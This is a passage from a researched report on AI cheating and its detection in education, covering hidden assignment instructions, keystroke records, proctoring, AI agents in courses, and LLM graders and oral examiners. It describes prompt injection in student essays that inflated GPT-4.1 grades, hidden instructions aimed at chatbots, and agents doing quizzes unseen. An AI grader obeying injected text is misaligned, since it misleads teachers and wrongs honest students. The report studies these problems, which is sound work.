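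How strong the evidence is depends on what the teacher asks for. A mention of *Frankenstein* would be strong evidence because hardly anyone would bring it into that essay by chance, but the word "moreover" would prove nothing. A teacher could check older essays on the same question to see how often students include the chosen detail anyway.

Still, the detail shows only that the hidden instruction influenced the essay. The student may have asked the chatbot for an outline, which the course might allow, and then written every sentence themselves. If the detail is missing, the teacher learns almost nothing, because the student may have typed a shorter request or edited the answer, or the chatbot may have ignored the instruction.

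The trap can also catch students who never used AI. Screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind and partially sighted people, can read white text like any other text, so a blind student may hear the sentence about *Frankenstein* as a normal requirement and follow it. Someone who copies the assignment into a translation program or their own notes may also see it. These false positives would disproportionately affect disabled students and second-language readers, and the resulting essays would look the same as those copied from a chatbot.

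Teachers could label the line as an instruction for AI systems only, which would warn screen-reader users but also reveal the trap to everyone else. Some students already know to look for it, and teachers report that students now remove hidden instructions before using a chatbot, so the trap mainly catches careless or inexperienced users. When the strange detail appears in a student's work, the teacher should first ask how the student received the assignment and why they included the detail.

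## Can evidence beyond the finished text do better?

A misconduct panel can't learn how a student worked on an essay from a detector's score or even a genuine watermark. Some institutions therefore collect evidence of how students work. One form is a process record, a log of how someone wrote a document, including keystrokes, pastes, drafts and timing. In online exams, monitoring software can also record the student through a webcam and restrict what the computer can do.

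### What writing tools record

Google Docs saves earlier versions of a document, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Browser extensions can turn this history into a video. The Chrome Web Store page *WriteHuman* lists one that replays any Google Doc its user can open. The University of Baltimore's writing program used an app that also counted edits, pastes and minutes of work, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Instead of Fighting AI, Some Teachers Work It Into Their Lessons* (2026).

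The companies that sell detectors have similar products. Grammarly Authorship separates typed text from pasted or AI-generated text. GPTZero's writing reports use a Google Doc's history to show editing time and large pastes. With Turnitin Clarity, students write in Turnitin's editor, and teachers can review the drafting afterwards. These records all start when the student opens the document and don't include what the student reads on a second screen.

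The records are useful because composing and copying produce different typing patterns. People who compose tend to type a phrase, stop to plan the next one, and go back to change a word. In a 2018 study for the testing organisation ETS, Deane et al. found that people drafting a text paused between words and sentences, and often jumped back within the sentence they had just written. People editing a text typed little and paused for a very long time before moving to another place. Copying involves less planning, so it tends to produce long, steady runs of typing with short pauses and few revisions.

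### Pasted text is easy to find

Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested how well such differences reveal AI use. They analysed 1,447 sessions in which 63 paid writers produced stories and essays and could accept short suggestions from GPT-3. In 194 of the sessions, the writer accepted fewer than three suggestions. No public dataset covered people who paste in a whole AI essay and edit it lightly, so Davalos and Zhang simulated 400 such sessions.

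A burst here is a stretch of text that appears without a pause of two seconds or more. The figures are medians:

| | Little or no AI | Regular AI suggestions | Simulated pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest burst, in characters | 242 | 167 | 1,477 |
| Long pauses per 100 recorded events | 1.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Time between keystrokes, in milliseconds | 112 | 144 | 145 |

A classifier that used these and five other measures detected nearly all the simulated pasting and misclassified only one of the 1,447 real sessions as pasting. A simpler rule that flagged any burst longer than 511 characters caught 97% of the pasting but also flagged 1.7% of the real sessions. The classifier was much worse at telling apart the sessions in the first two columns, because AI suggestions arrived in small steps between the writer's own sentences.

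Davalos and Zhang regard this as a strength, because many courses allow some AI help. But a process record can then miss heavy reliance on AI. The writers kept 93% of the characters that GPT-3 suggested, so someone who accepted one suggestion after another could have contributed very little. In a separate dataset, programmers left unchanged only 14% of the code suggestions they accepted. Code has to run, which may force programmers to check it, but the two groups also had different tasks and received suggestions of different lengths.

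The near-perfect result on pasting is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers defined the behaviour that the classifier found. Large blocks of text can also appear for innocent reasons, such as drafting in another program, dictating the essay, working offline or pasting in a template from the teacher. Davalos and Zhang therefore say that a flag can justify a conversation with the student but not a finding of misconduct.

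### Retyped text is harder to find

A student who types out an AI answer leaves no paste in the log. The best evidence on retyping comes from the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home to prove their English to universities. The test blocks pasting, so anyone using an outside answer has to type it. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses to a five-minute writing task, using about 12,000 that exam monitors had confirmed as copied and 126,000 from sessions with no violations. The model received the timing of key presses and the kind of action, such as typing or deleting, but not the words.

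At a false positive rate of 1%, the best model caught 41% of the copied responses. A simpler model that used only summary figures, such as the average pause, caught 13%, which means much of the evidence is in the order of the keystrokes. If 5% of test takers copied their answers, the best model would flag 207 copied responses and 95 honest ones in every 10,000. About 69% of its flags would be right, but it would miss nearly 300 copied responses.

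This is a better test of real use than the simulation, but the monitors' decisions partly determined the result. The monitors confirmed a case only when an AI-text detector and the video both supported it. Cheats who evaded both may be among the "clean" sessions, and they may also be harder to recognise from their typing.

The false positive rate was 0.2% for test takers in Northern America, 1.5% in Southern Asia and 2.8% in Eastern Asia. Niu and colleagues call these differences small because the model correctly cleared at least 97% of people in every group. But the rate in Eastern Asia was about 12 times the rate in Northern America, and the chance of a false accusation matters to honest test takers. Undetected copying in the "clean" sessions could explain some of the gap, as could different keyboards or ways of entering text.

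Students may also reword an AI answer as they type. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had 34 people retype ChatGPT's answers and 90 people paraphrase AI answers. Both groups also wrote their own answers. When the task was to tell retyped answers from original ones, one of the better models misclassified 4% of one kind and 12% of the other. The paper defines its error rates inconsistently, so it is unclear which figure is the false positive rate. For paraphrased answers, the best model misclassified about 17% of each kind, so it flagged roughly one in six honest samples.

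The models also performed poorly on data from other sources. When Mehta and colleagues trained one on two older typing datasets and tested it on the AI-assisted answers and their honest counterparts, it got 95% of one class wrong and 1% of the other, which means it gave nearly everything the same label. Text detectors have a similar weakness with unfamiliar writing, so a university would need to test a typing model on its own students and assignments before relying on it.

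### Typing simulators

Some tools now fake process records, much as humanizers disguise AI text. Typing simulators enter AI text into a document at a human pace, according to a June 2026 New York Times report relayed by 이 (2026) in *AI로 과제해도 걸릴 일 없다?*. The Oman Observer reports that they also fabricate typos, deletions and revisions, so the version history looks like ordinary writing.

Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, claims that humanizers and typing simulators now beat detectors. The news reports give no detection rates for the simulators, but Mehta and colleagues tested three models on forged typing that the team had generated. Two of the models accepted more than 93% of the forgeries as genuine. After retraining on similar forgeries, both rejected all of them. The third model rejected them all without retraining, although it made many errors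 on ordinary samples. The researchers warn that these results apply only to their own method of forgery, so a different simulator could still succeed.

Typing simulators mainly make a normal-looking process record weaker evidence of innocence. Suppose that 95% of honest students have such a record, compared with 10% of students who submit AI text. A normal record then divides the odds of AI use by 9.5. If simulators raise the 10% to 80%, it divides the odds by only 1.2. A sudden block of 1,000 words would still be evidence that the text came from elsewhere, but the students with such a block would increasingly be careless cheats and honest students who drafted in another program.

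### What honest students give up

Process records can still help honest students. The OIA criticised one university for never asking how a student had worked on an assignment, and a detailed version history can help answer that question. Gortmaker (2026), in *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, argues that replaying the writing process gives teachers and students something to discuss, whereas a detector's score is a black box. He also warns that replacing take-home essays with in-class writing sacrifices a lot, especially in advanced college work. A two-hour exam can't assess how a student develops an argument over several weeks, so process records would be valuable if they allowed teachers to keep setting take-home essays.

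Detailed records of the writing process also show teachers false starts, abandoned opinions and work at three in the morning. Students may write more cautiously if they know someone might replay every deleted sentence. Less detailed records would reduce this problem. Davalos and Zhang found that logs of how much text changed, saved as rarely as every 45 seconds, were enough to reveal simulated pasting in programming work. Such logs need not contain the words themselves. Recognising retyped text requires much more detail, including the exact timing of each keystroke.

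Accessibility is a bigger problem for systems that restrict how students write. Mehta and colleagues disabled pasting and had participants in the paraphrasing study turn off autocorrect and grammar tools. A dyslexic student may depend on those tools, and a student who can't type comfortably may dictate. Pauses and bursts of typing differ between first- and second-language writers. Davalos and Zhang want institutions to measure false positive rates for different groups before using process records, tell students what the software logs, and show them the same timeline their teachers see.

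Even when supplying a record is voluntary, a student who wrote the first draft on paper may look suspicious for having none if most of the class supplies one. A university could avoid this by accepting notes, earlier drafts or a conversation instead.

### Comparing a submission with earlier work

Authorship verification compares a submission with work the student wrote earlier, ideally under supervision. The software measures habits such as sentence length, punctuation and the use of common words like "of" and "but", then estimates whether the same person wrote both texts. This could protect a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, because the new essay should still match their old ones.

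But a first-year student's writing may match their earlier work less well because they have learned to build longer arguments and use technical vocabulary. An essay written over three weeks will also differ from one written in a 40-minute exam. If the software wrongly reported a mismatch for 5% of honest essays, a class of 200 honest students would produce ten false alarms. The real rate would depend on how much supervised writing was available and how similar the assignments were.

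Earlier coursework is a poor baseline if the student also used AI for it. A new AI-written essay might then match it, while the first essay the student wrote alone might not. A match is also weaker evidence that the student wrote the essay now that LLMs can imitate an individual's style, as they did in Epoch AI's test.

*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes typing patterns as a biometric that can identify a person. Niu and colleagues used them to look for cheating rings, in which one helper secretly takes the test for many people. Their method compares typing and mouse movements from two test sessions and estimates whether the same person completed both. At a false positive rate of 1%, it correctly matched 89% of the session pairs that came from the same person, compared with 73% using typing alone and 40% using mouse movements alone.

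All those sessions took place within three months, so typing habits had little time to change. The pairs also came from honest test takers, whereas a hired helper might deliberately vary their typing. More importantly for coursework, the method identifies who typed the text, so a student who retypes a chatbot's essay would correctly match their own earlier sessions.

Knowing the individual may not help much with that problem either. Mehta and colleagues trained a separate model for each person to distinguish composing from copying or paraphrasing, and these models did barely better than a shared model tested on new people. However, most of the people in that comparison came from older datasets with no AI-assisted writing.

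### Monitoring online exams

A lockdown browser stops students from opening other programs or web pages during an exam, and usually blocks copying and pasting. It controls only the computer it runs on, and *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) points out that students can get around it with a second device. Video monitoring can catch some of this cheating, but the paper describes it as invasive and dependent on costly human oversight.

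AI proctoring software analyses the video, sound and other data from an exam. According to Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, it can check a test taker's identity by face, voice or typing. It can also flag someone who looks away from the screen, makes unusual movements or has another person in the room. None of these is cheating in itself. Honorlock, a proctoring company, warns in *The AI Only Trap* that software may flag students for coughing or shifting in their chair. An instructor can then face dozens of alerts for one exam and leave many of them unreviewed. Honorlock sells human review of such alerts, so it benefits from this argument, but the problem is plausible because students are likely to cough, fidget or look away during an exam that lasts hours.

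Human review is the usual answer to such errors, and Belzak and colleagues, who all worked for Duolingo, tested how well it works. In early 2025 they attached fake alerts for copied typing to 170 sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found a problem. The proctors, who didn't know about the experiment, reviewed these sessions along with real cases and dismissed only half of the fake alerts.

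The guidelines were probably partly to blame. They told proctors to look for supporting evidence in the video, but "irregular typing patterns" counted as such evidence. A proctor could therefore confirm an alert about typing by pointing to the typing. Duolingo removed that item, told proctors to look for an outside source of answers, and ruled out upholding an alert without suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second experiment with another 170 sessions, proctors dismissed 71% of the fake alerts:

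| Test takers | Fake alerts dismissed, original guidelines | Fake alerts dismissed, revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |
| All nationalities | 50% | 71% |

Each nationality group had only 15 to 30 test takers per experiment, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the gap between Chinese and Western test takers under the original guidelines was so large that it was unlikely to be due to chance. The typing model also had its highest false positive rate in Eastern Asia, so the reviewers may have added to the software's bias there instead of correcting it.

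If the software flags 1% of honest test takers and proctors uphold 29% of those flags, about 29 in every 10,000 honest test takers would have an alert upheld. The real number could be higher, because the experiment used sessions that had already passed review, and people whom the software flags by mistake may look more suspicious on video. Stricter guidelines may also clear more cheaters. Proctors dismissed 13% of genuine alerts after the change, up from 9%, and Duolingo doesn't know how many of those people had cheated.

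Error rates can differ by skin tone and disability as well as nationality. In a 2022 study of automated proctoring, Yoder-Himes and colleagues found that the software was more likely to flag students with darker skin for review. That result is for one product and may not apply to later versions, but any system that depends on recognising faces should have its error rates checked separately for different skin tones. Disabled students face a similar risk when software treats unusual movement, speech or eye contact as suspicious. A student who has tics or needs to read questions aloud may set off alerts throughout an exam. Telling reviewers about a student's approved adjustments helps only if they check them before judging an alert. The EU's AI Act classes this kind of exam monitoring as high-risk.

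Live-answer assistants make cheating harder to detect. These AI tools can take in a question from a screen or microphone and supply an answer during the exam. If the assistant runs on a second device, the lockdown browser can't access it, and the only evidence left may be a glance to one side. When the student writes an answer, the typing may also look like copying, but a multiple-choice exam requires only a click, so there is no typing to examine.

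### Agents inside online courses

An AI agent can leave even less evidence in an online course, where nobody is watching through a webcam. As described earlier, California faculty reported agents submitting assignments in Canvas, and Mills demonstrated Perplexity's Comet browser completing quizzes. These are credible accounts of what agents can do, but they don't show how many students use them.

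Companies have responded more to products and advertising than to AI tools' ability to do coursework. Instructure, which owns Canvas, sent the cease-and-desist letter to the makers of Einstein. Perplexity, whose Comet browser can still do a whole assignment, told the reporters behind the Oman Observer article that it had dropped an advertising agency that had "taken liberties" and had reminded its social media partners to focus on appropriate uses of the browser.

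Legal letters are also less useful when new tools are easy to make. Watkins (2026) warns in *Our Course Materials Have a New Audience* that anyone can now use AI to build a cheating tool without conventional programming, and notes that teachers can use the same technology in response.

As Blackboard has conceded, learning platforms have trouble telling an AI agent from a student. The agent can work in the student's browser and under the student's login, so the server receives the same page requests and quiz answers that a person would send. An agent might stand out if it finishes a 40-minute quiz in two minutes, but it might go unnoticed if it works at a normal speed.

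More detailed monitoring might help, since Niu and colleagues could often identify people from their typing and mouse movements. But they tested whether two sessions came from the same person, not whether a human was present. A platform would also have to record this data from every student throughout the course to catch those who use agents, and it still couldn't detect a student who reads the quiz on a laptop and asks a chatbot for the answers on a phone.

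### Professional testers return to exam centres

Organisations with far more money for exam security than a typical university department have started to give up on remote testing. For example, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global professional body based in Britain, holds its scheduled exams in centres from March 2026, except in countries that have none, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. On 4 November 2025, it stopped selling remote places in most countries for exams that students can book at any time, though students could still use places they had already bought. Its diploma in sustainability remains available remotely everywhere.

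ACCA attributes the change to concerns about security "as technology evolves" and doesn't mention AI. But its chief executive, Helen Brand, believes online safeguards can't keep pace with modern cheating methods, particularly those that use AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*.

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) has made a similar change to the LSAT, the main entrance test for American law schools. In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, LSAC's chief of staff, Krinsky, announced in February 2026 that almost everyone would have to take the test at a centre from August. She gives security as the main reason and adds that remote test takers have more technical problems. She doesn't mention AI either. According to ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*,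 39% of the 26,559 test takers in August 2025 took the test remotely.

LSAC also holds some scores while it investigates possible problems. Remote test takers are about 40% of the total but account for most of these holds, so they are more than one and a half times as likely to have a score held as people who test in a centre. This doesn't prove that they cheat more, because LSAC may check remote sessions more closely or find more irregularities in them that turn out to be innocent.

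The two decisions are good evidence that experienced testers no longer trust remote monitoring enough for their most important exams, but they are weaker evidence about AI in particular. The LSAT change followed a scandal over cheating services in mainland China, where organised groups could have caused serious damage without an LLM. Neither announcement includes an estimate of how many people cheated. Not every tester has reached the same conclusion, since Duolingo still relies on remote exams with several layers of checks.

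Test centres can be hard to reach. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* quotes ACCA students who say there is one centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon or Cornwall. One reported a 280-mile round trip. Some students thought there had been quite a lot of cheating in remote exams, and one commenter blamed a cheating minority for spoiling things for everyone else. Others planned to watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026. A fall would be some evidence of earlier cheating, but tiredness from travel and unfamiliar equipment could also lower results.

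Kilian (2026), in *No Room for Flexibility*, accepts the security argument for the LSAT but worries about applicants who already face obstacles on the way to law school. LSAC allows remote testing for people who live far from a test centre or have certain medical or disability-related needs (Krinsky, *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*). These exceptions are necessary, but they will probably make disabled people a much larger share of the remaining remote test takers. Monitoring errors will then fall disproportionately on people whose movements, speech or equipment the software is more likely to misread.

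## Can AI graders and AI examiners be relied on?

A supervised exam or a conversation with students about their work can show what they can do without help. Both take staff time, and some institutions are trying to save that time with AI. An AI grader assigns marks to student work, usually from a written rubric that describes what each mark requires. An AI examiner also conducts the conversation.

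An LLM grader receives the assignment, the rubric and the student's text, much as a human marker would, and returns a score and an explanation. Programs have scored essays since the 1960s, but the early ones mainly measured surface features. LLMs can also respond to argument and the use of evidence, and they can apply a new rubric without training on essays already marked by people. The explanation helps a teacher check the score against the essay, but it doesn't reliably show how the model arrived at the score.

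### A national exam in Estonia

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) uses essays from a national trial in spring 2024 in Estonia, which is moving its school-leaving exams onto computers. Two people marked each of the 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade essays. The rubric has nine criteria, from argumentation to punctuation, each worth 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 27.

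The researchers sent each essay to a model nine times, once per criterion, so that the score for spelling couldn't influence the score for argument. Each request contained the exam task, the definition of every mark and, for the ninth grade, summaries of the texts students had to discuss. Marking all the ninth-grade essays with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

The table compares each model's total with the average of the two human marks:

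| Model | Average difference from human marks | Average size of error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ninth grade (human average 16.1)** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.7 | 4.2 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.1 | 3.0 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.7 | 2.9 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | +0.5 | 2.7 | 67% |
| o4-mini | 0.0 | 2.7 | 68% |
| **Twelfth grade (human average 13.9)** | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.7 | 3.4 | 55% |
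| GPT-4.1 | +4.7 | 5.0 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, told to be stricter | +4.3 | 4.7 | 39% |

On average, o4-mini's marks were neither too high nor too low, but on a typical essay they differed from the human mark by 2.7 points, a tenth of the scale. GPT-4.1 gave the older students nearly five points too many, and telling it to be stricter reduced the excess by less than half a point.

The human range in the last column is generous. Its lower end is the sum of the lower of the two human marks on each criterion, and its upper end is the sum of the higher marks. If one marker gives 3 and 1 on two criteria and the other gives 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the range runs from 2 to 6. Even so, the best model fell outside the range for about a third of the essays. Karjus and colleagues write in their conclusion that the models always stayed within the human range, but their figures contradict this.

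Their broader claim, that the models came close to human performance on many individual criteria, holds up better. Human markers disagree too. In Estonia's real twelfth-grade exam, an essay goes to a third marker if the first two marks differ by more than 30%, and this happened to 8.5% of 7,672 essays in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed that year, 60% got a higher score. Students probably appeal when they have good reason to, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about the typical essay, but the human marks are clearly an imperfect standard.

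The team also trained simpler statistical programs on the human marks, using features such as the number of corrections a grammar checker made. These programs did better than the LLMs on punctuation, spelling and formatting, partly because they could give fractions of a point. A school could use them for those criteria and an LLM for argument.

### Three universities, three different results

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that a university needs more than a good model and a good rubric, though the Estonian results might suggest otherwise. They collected 761 officially marked psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. They tried 27 prompts with each of three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) on a fifth of the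 assignments, then used each model's best prompt to mark the other 608.

The ranges below cover the three models. The rank correlation is 1 if a model put the assignments in the same order as the human markers, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

| University | Rank correlation | Same degree class as the human mark | Average error, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.58–0.67 | 55–62% | 5.0–6.3 |
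| Nottingham | 0.43–0.46 | 48–57% | 5.1–5.9 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.34–0.43 | 34–37% | 8.3–8.6 |

In an earlier study of psychology degrees, correlations between pairs of human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. The models' correlations fell within that range at Cambridge and below it at the other two universities. No model was best at every university. GPT-5.4 ranked the Cambridge assignments most accurately of the three models and the Manchester ones least accurately.

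The best prompt also varied. On average, giving the models the university's full rubric didn't improve any model's marks, and it made Gemini's worse by 1.3 points. Gemini's best prompt at Cambridge did include the full rubric, but that may be chance, since the researchers had only 27 Cambridge assignments for comparing prompts.

All three models also squeezed the marks towards the middle. Where human marks differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by only about three. On average, the models gave nearly 12 points more than the human markers to work that humans had marked below 50, and nearly 12 points fewer to work with a first-class mark of 70 or more. Some of this would happen even with a perfect grader, because an essay with an unusually high mark is more likely to have had a generous marker. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the study can't separate that effect from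 the models' own errors. But a student whose degree class depends on a few excellent essays would have good reason to object to being graded by these models.

Universities often deal with unreliable marking by adding a second marker, which works when the two people make different mistakes. Averaging the marks of these three models was not reliably better than using the best single model, because their mistakes were similar. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Agreement among the models was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, which also had the lowest agreement between the models and the human markers.

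Repeating the marking doesn't help either. When the researchers had each model mark the same work five times, it gave the same degree class for 87% to 99% of the assignments. This consistency is useful, but it means that a model will usually repeat a wrong mark.

The direction of the errors is also hard to predict. GPT-4.1 marked Estonian students too generously, while all three models tested in Britain marked too low on average. A university therefore can't rely on a correction that worked elsewhere. Corsi and colleagues recommend that each institution test a grader on its own assignments and repeat the test whenever the model changes. They didn't show the models any examples of marked work. Doing so might have improved the results, but an institution would need to test that locally.

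### Why AI-written work scores well

Human markers, like AI graders, can give AI-written essays high marks. At the University of Reading, human markers missed nearly all the exam scripts written by GPT-4 and gave them slightly higher marks than real students' work.

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined where such points come from. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature marked 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. Students had written six of the essays, and four LLMs had written the other 24. The LLM essays averaged 71.8 points and the student essays 53.4, a gap of 18.35 points:

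| Criterion | Contribution to the LLMs' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Spelling norms | +4.72 |
| Register (a style suited to the genre) | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | +2.47 |
| Sentence construction | +2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | +2.06 |
| Seven other criteria together | +8.5 |
| Avoiding repeated words | −0.06 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

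Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the gap between the LLM and student essays. Every reader gave every LLM essay full marks for spelling, and 70 of the 72 register ratings were also at the maximum. The students did better on creative content and natural phrasing, though the readers agreed only weakly with each other on those criteria.

This study is very small, with only two student essays from each of three school levels, and the gap shrinks from 25 points in elementary school to 9 in high school. The readers also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from LLMs, and they guessed each essay's source while marking it. Their rubric gives half its points to expression, compared with 10 out of 45 in the official Korean framework it drew on. The LLM essays stayed ahead under other weightings, but the exact percentages apply only to these essays and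 readers. The audit is more useful for showing how a rubric that rewards correct, well-organised prose can favour a chatbot even when its ideas are less original.

An AI grader might add to that advantage. In the British study, measurable features of the writing, together with the university the work came from, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in human marks. Sentence complexity was related to the models' marks but not to the human ones. If AI graders give higher marks for fluent, elaborate prose, students who let a chatbot polish their work should benefit.

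That is still an inference, and the most direct evidence in these studies comes from a small experiment in Estonia. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 twelfth-grade essays and then mark them. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points and one 26. It had given real students an average of 18.2, and the two human markers had awarded full marks only nine times between them across 764 essays.

The result has several possible explanations. The model had received the marking criteria as writing advice, so the essays may really have met them. GPT-4.1 was also a lenient grader for this age group, and it may give higher marks to text that resembles its own. No human marked the generated essays, so we can't tell these explanations apart from this experiment.

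A proper test of favouritism would have human markers and an AI grader score the same mixture of student and AI essays, with the authorship hidden. If the human markers scored the AI essays three points higher than the student essays and the AI grader scored them eight points higher, the extra five points would be evidence that the grader favours AI writing. The Estonian, British and Korean studies didn't make this comparison, so they don't show whether such favouritism exists.

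### Instructions inside a submission

An LLM grader receives the rubric and the student's essay in the same request, and it can mistake text in the essay for instructions. Students can exploit this by putting instructions to the grader in their submissions, which is called prompt injection. Some teachers use a similar technique when they put hidden instructions in assignments.

Karjus and colleagues tested an injected instruction on 100 ninth-grade essays, again with GPT-4.1. It raised the total score by an average of 6.43 out of 27 points, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. Their grading prompt had no protection against such instructions, so a better-designed system should do better. In tests with five models, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) found that manipulation raised scores in 56.9% of attempts on average, and that filters sharply reduced this rate but did not eliminate it.

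A person who reads the essay would probably notice an instruction to the AI grader, but a lecturer who looks only at the scores wouldn't. A score inflated this way doesn't measure the student's ability, even if the student wrote all of the essay itself.

### Oral exams at New York University

Oral exams, or vivas, test whether students can explain and defend their work, which a finished essay can't show. According to *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025), vivas let examiners judge both the originality of a submission and the student's grasp of the subject. But they take a lot of staff time, and an examiner's judgement is hard to check afterwards without a full transcript.

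Students in a course on managing AI products at New York University's Stern School of Business handed in thoughtful project reports, but many couldn't explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. Their teachers therefore built an AI examiner, which they describe in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026).

It served as the final exam for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students took it at home, at any time within nine days, and had to record themselves on a webcam. A voice agent first confirmed the student's identity. A second agent, given a summary of the student's project, asked about the project's goals, data and weaknesses. A third discussed a case study from the course. The exams lasted 22 minutes on average in the autumn and 30 in the spring.

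Grading cost $0.29 per exam in the autumn and about $0.96 in the spring, when the final step used a more expensive model. A $99 monthly subscription covered all the speech. A large course would soon use up the subscription's allowance, and a 30-minute exam would then cost about $3.40, so the 42 cents per student in the headline of The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams* is too low for planning a large course. At $3.40 each, 1,000 exams would still cost about a seventh as much as using two human examiners at $25 an hour each.

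Three LLMs scored each transcript on five criteria worth four points each. Each model then received the others' scores and reasons and could revise its own. A final model combined the results. In the autumn, all three gave the same score on a criterion 29% of the time before this exchange and 74% afterwards. In the spring, agreement rose from 49% to 86%.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos believe the models revised their scores because of the evidence, since the models cited particular passages when changing them. That may be true, but the increase in agreement doesn't show that the scores became more accurate. The models had received one another's answers, and the British study found that models can agree closely while making the same mistakes.

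The human check was too informal to settle this. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 autumn exams, and the instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of the lower scores. The models may have identified real weaknesses, or the instructor may simply have found their detailed arguments and quotations persuasive. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they still need experts to mark a random sample without seeing the AI scores.

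One result gives modest evidence that the scores reflected real knowledge. In the autumn, students averaged only 1.9 out of 4 on designing experiments, and the teachers realised that they had given the topic too little time. After they taught it more thoroughly, the next group averaged 2.7. The students and the examiner were both different the second time, so better teaching may not explain the whole increase.

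### What went wrong, and what students thought

The autumn examiner asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns. The team added a program that detected this and requested a single question, which cut the share to 11%. The examiner also treated five seconds of silence as a dropped call, so it interrupted students who were thinking. Extending the limit to 15 seconds wasn't enough, and the team plans to use 30.

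The agent also failed to choose case studies at random. It had instructions to pick one of eight, but in the first week it picked the same one in six of seven exams, so early students could have told their friends what to prepare. In the spring, ordinary code made the random choice instead, and no case came up in more than 22% of exams.

According to Fortune's *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* (2026), a voice cloned from a business school professor greeted the students. Students called it aggressive and condescending, though the team had expected a familiar voice to feel natural. The complaints ended when the team replaced it with a calm stock voice.

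About 30 students answered a survey each term, before they knew their grades:

| Share of students who... | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| agreed that the exam tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| agreed that the questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| agreed that the examiner felt fair | 33% | 56% |
| found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |
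| would prefer an AI oral exam | 13% | 25% |

The changes between terms may explain the improvements, but the team changed several things at once and the students were different. Students liked choosing when to take the exam. Some disliked getting different questions from their classmates, a complaint that is hard to avoid when an exam adapts to each answer.

The format can also reward quick speech instead of understanding. One international student knew the material but struggled to put it into English under pressure. People who stammer or need longer to form an answer face a similar problem. But some students with anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than a typical exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend adjustable pacing, an ungraded practice session and a written alternative before anyone uses the format more widely.

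### Later trials

The New York examiner is now open to instructors at any institution. The tool's website, NYU Stern's *Viva*, reports that more than 1,000 students have taken one of its exams. By default, instructors have to release the grades, and the software flags large disagreements between the models for review. The site gives no new evidence that the grades are accurate.

Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, tried a typed version in an AI course with 11 students at the University of Illinois. One agent talked to the student, while a hidden one had the rubric, scored the answers and suggested what to ask next. The first agent never received the model answers, so it shouldn't have been able to reveal them. Students made 41 attempts, which didn't count towards their course grades, and a typical attempt cost $0.27.

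Before using the system in class, Challen and Zilles tested it on LLMs playing students of different abilities. On a real topic, an LLM may draw on knowledge that its student is supposed to lack, so the researchers invented a scientific procedure and gave each simulated student only the facts it was meant to know. After revisions, the system gave all 11 simulated students the expected grade.

The system did much worse with real students. When a second model re-marked the transcripts without seeing the original grades, only 35% of the grades matched exactly. The system had awarded the top grade 20 times, and the second model awarded it twice. The system's own model, GPT-5.2, was also much stricter when it marked the finished transcripts, so the choice of model wasn't the main reason for the gap. During the conversation, the hidden agent had given students too much credit for points they made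 only after very specific questions.

Human examiners can also lead a student to the answer, and they don't always agree on how much credit to give. Challen and Zilles independently marked ten transcripts and gave the same grade on six. Their audit covers few students and doesn't show which grades were right, but it exposed a fault that tests with simulated students hadn't revealed. They now plan to base the final grade on a second reading of the whole transcript.

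### Does live questioning restore the evidence?

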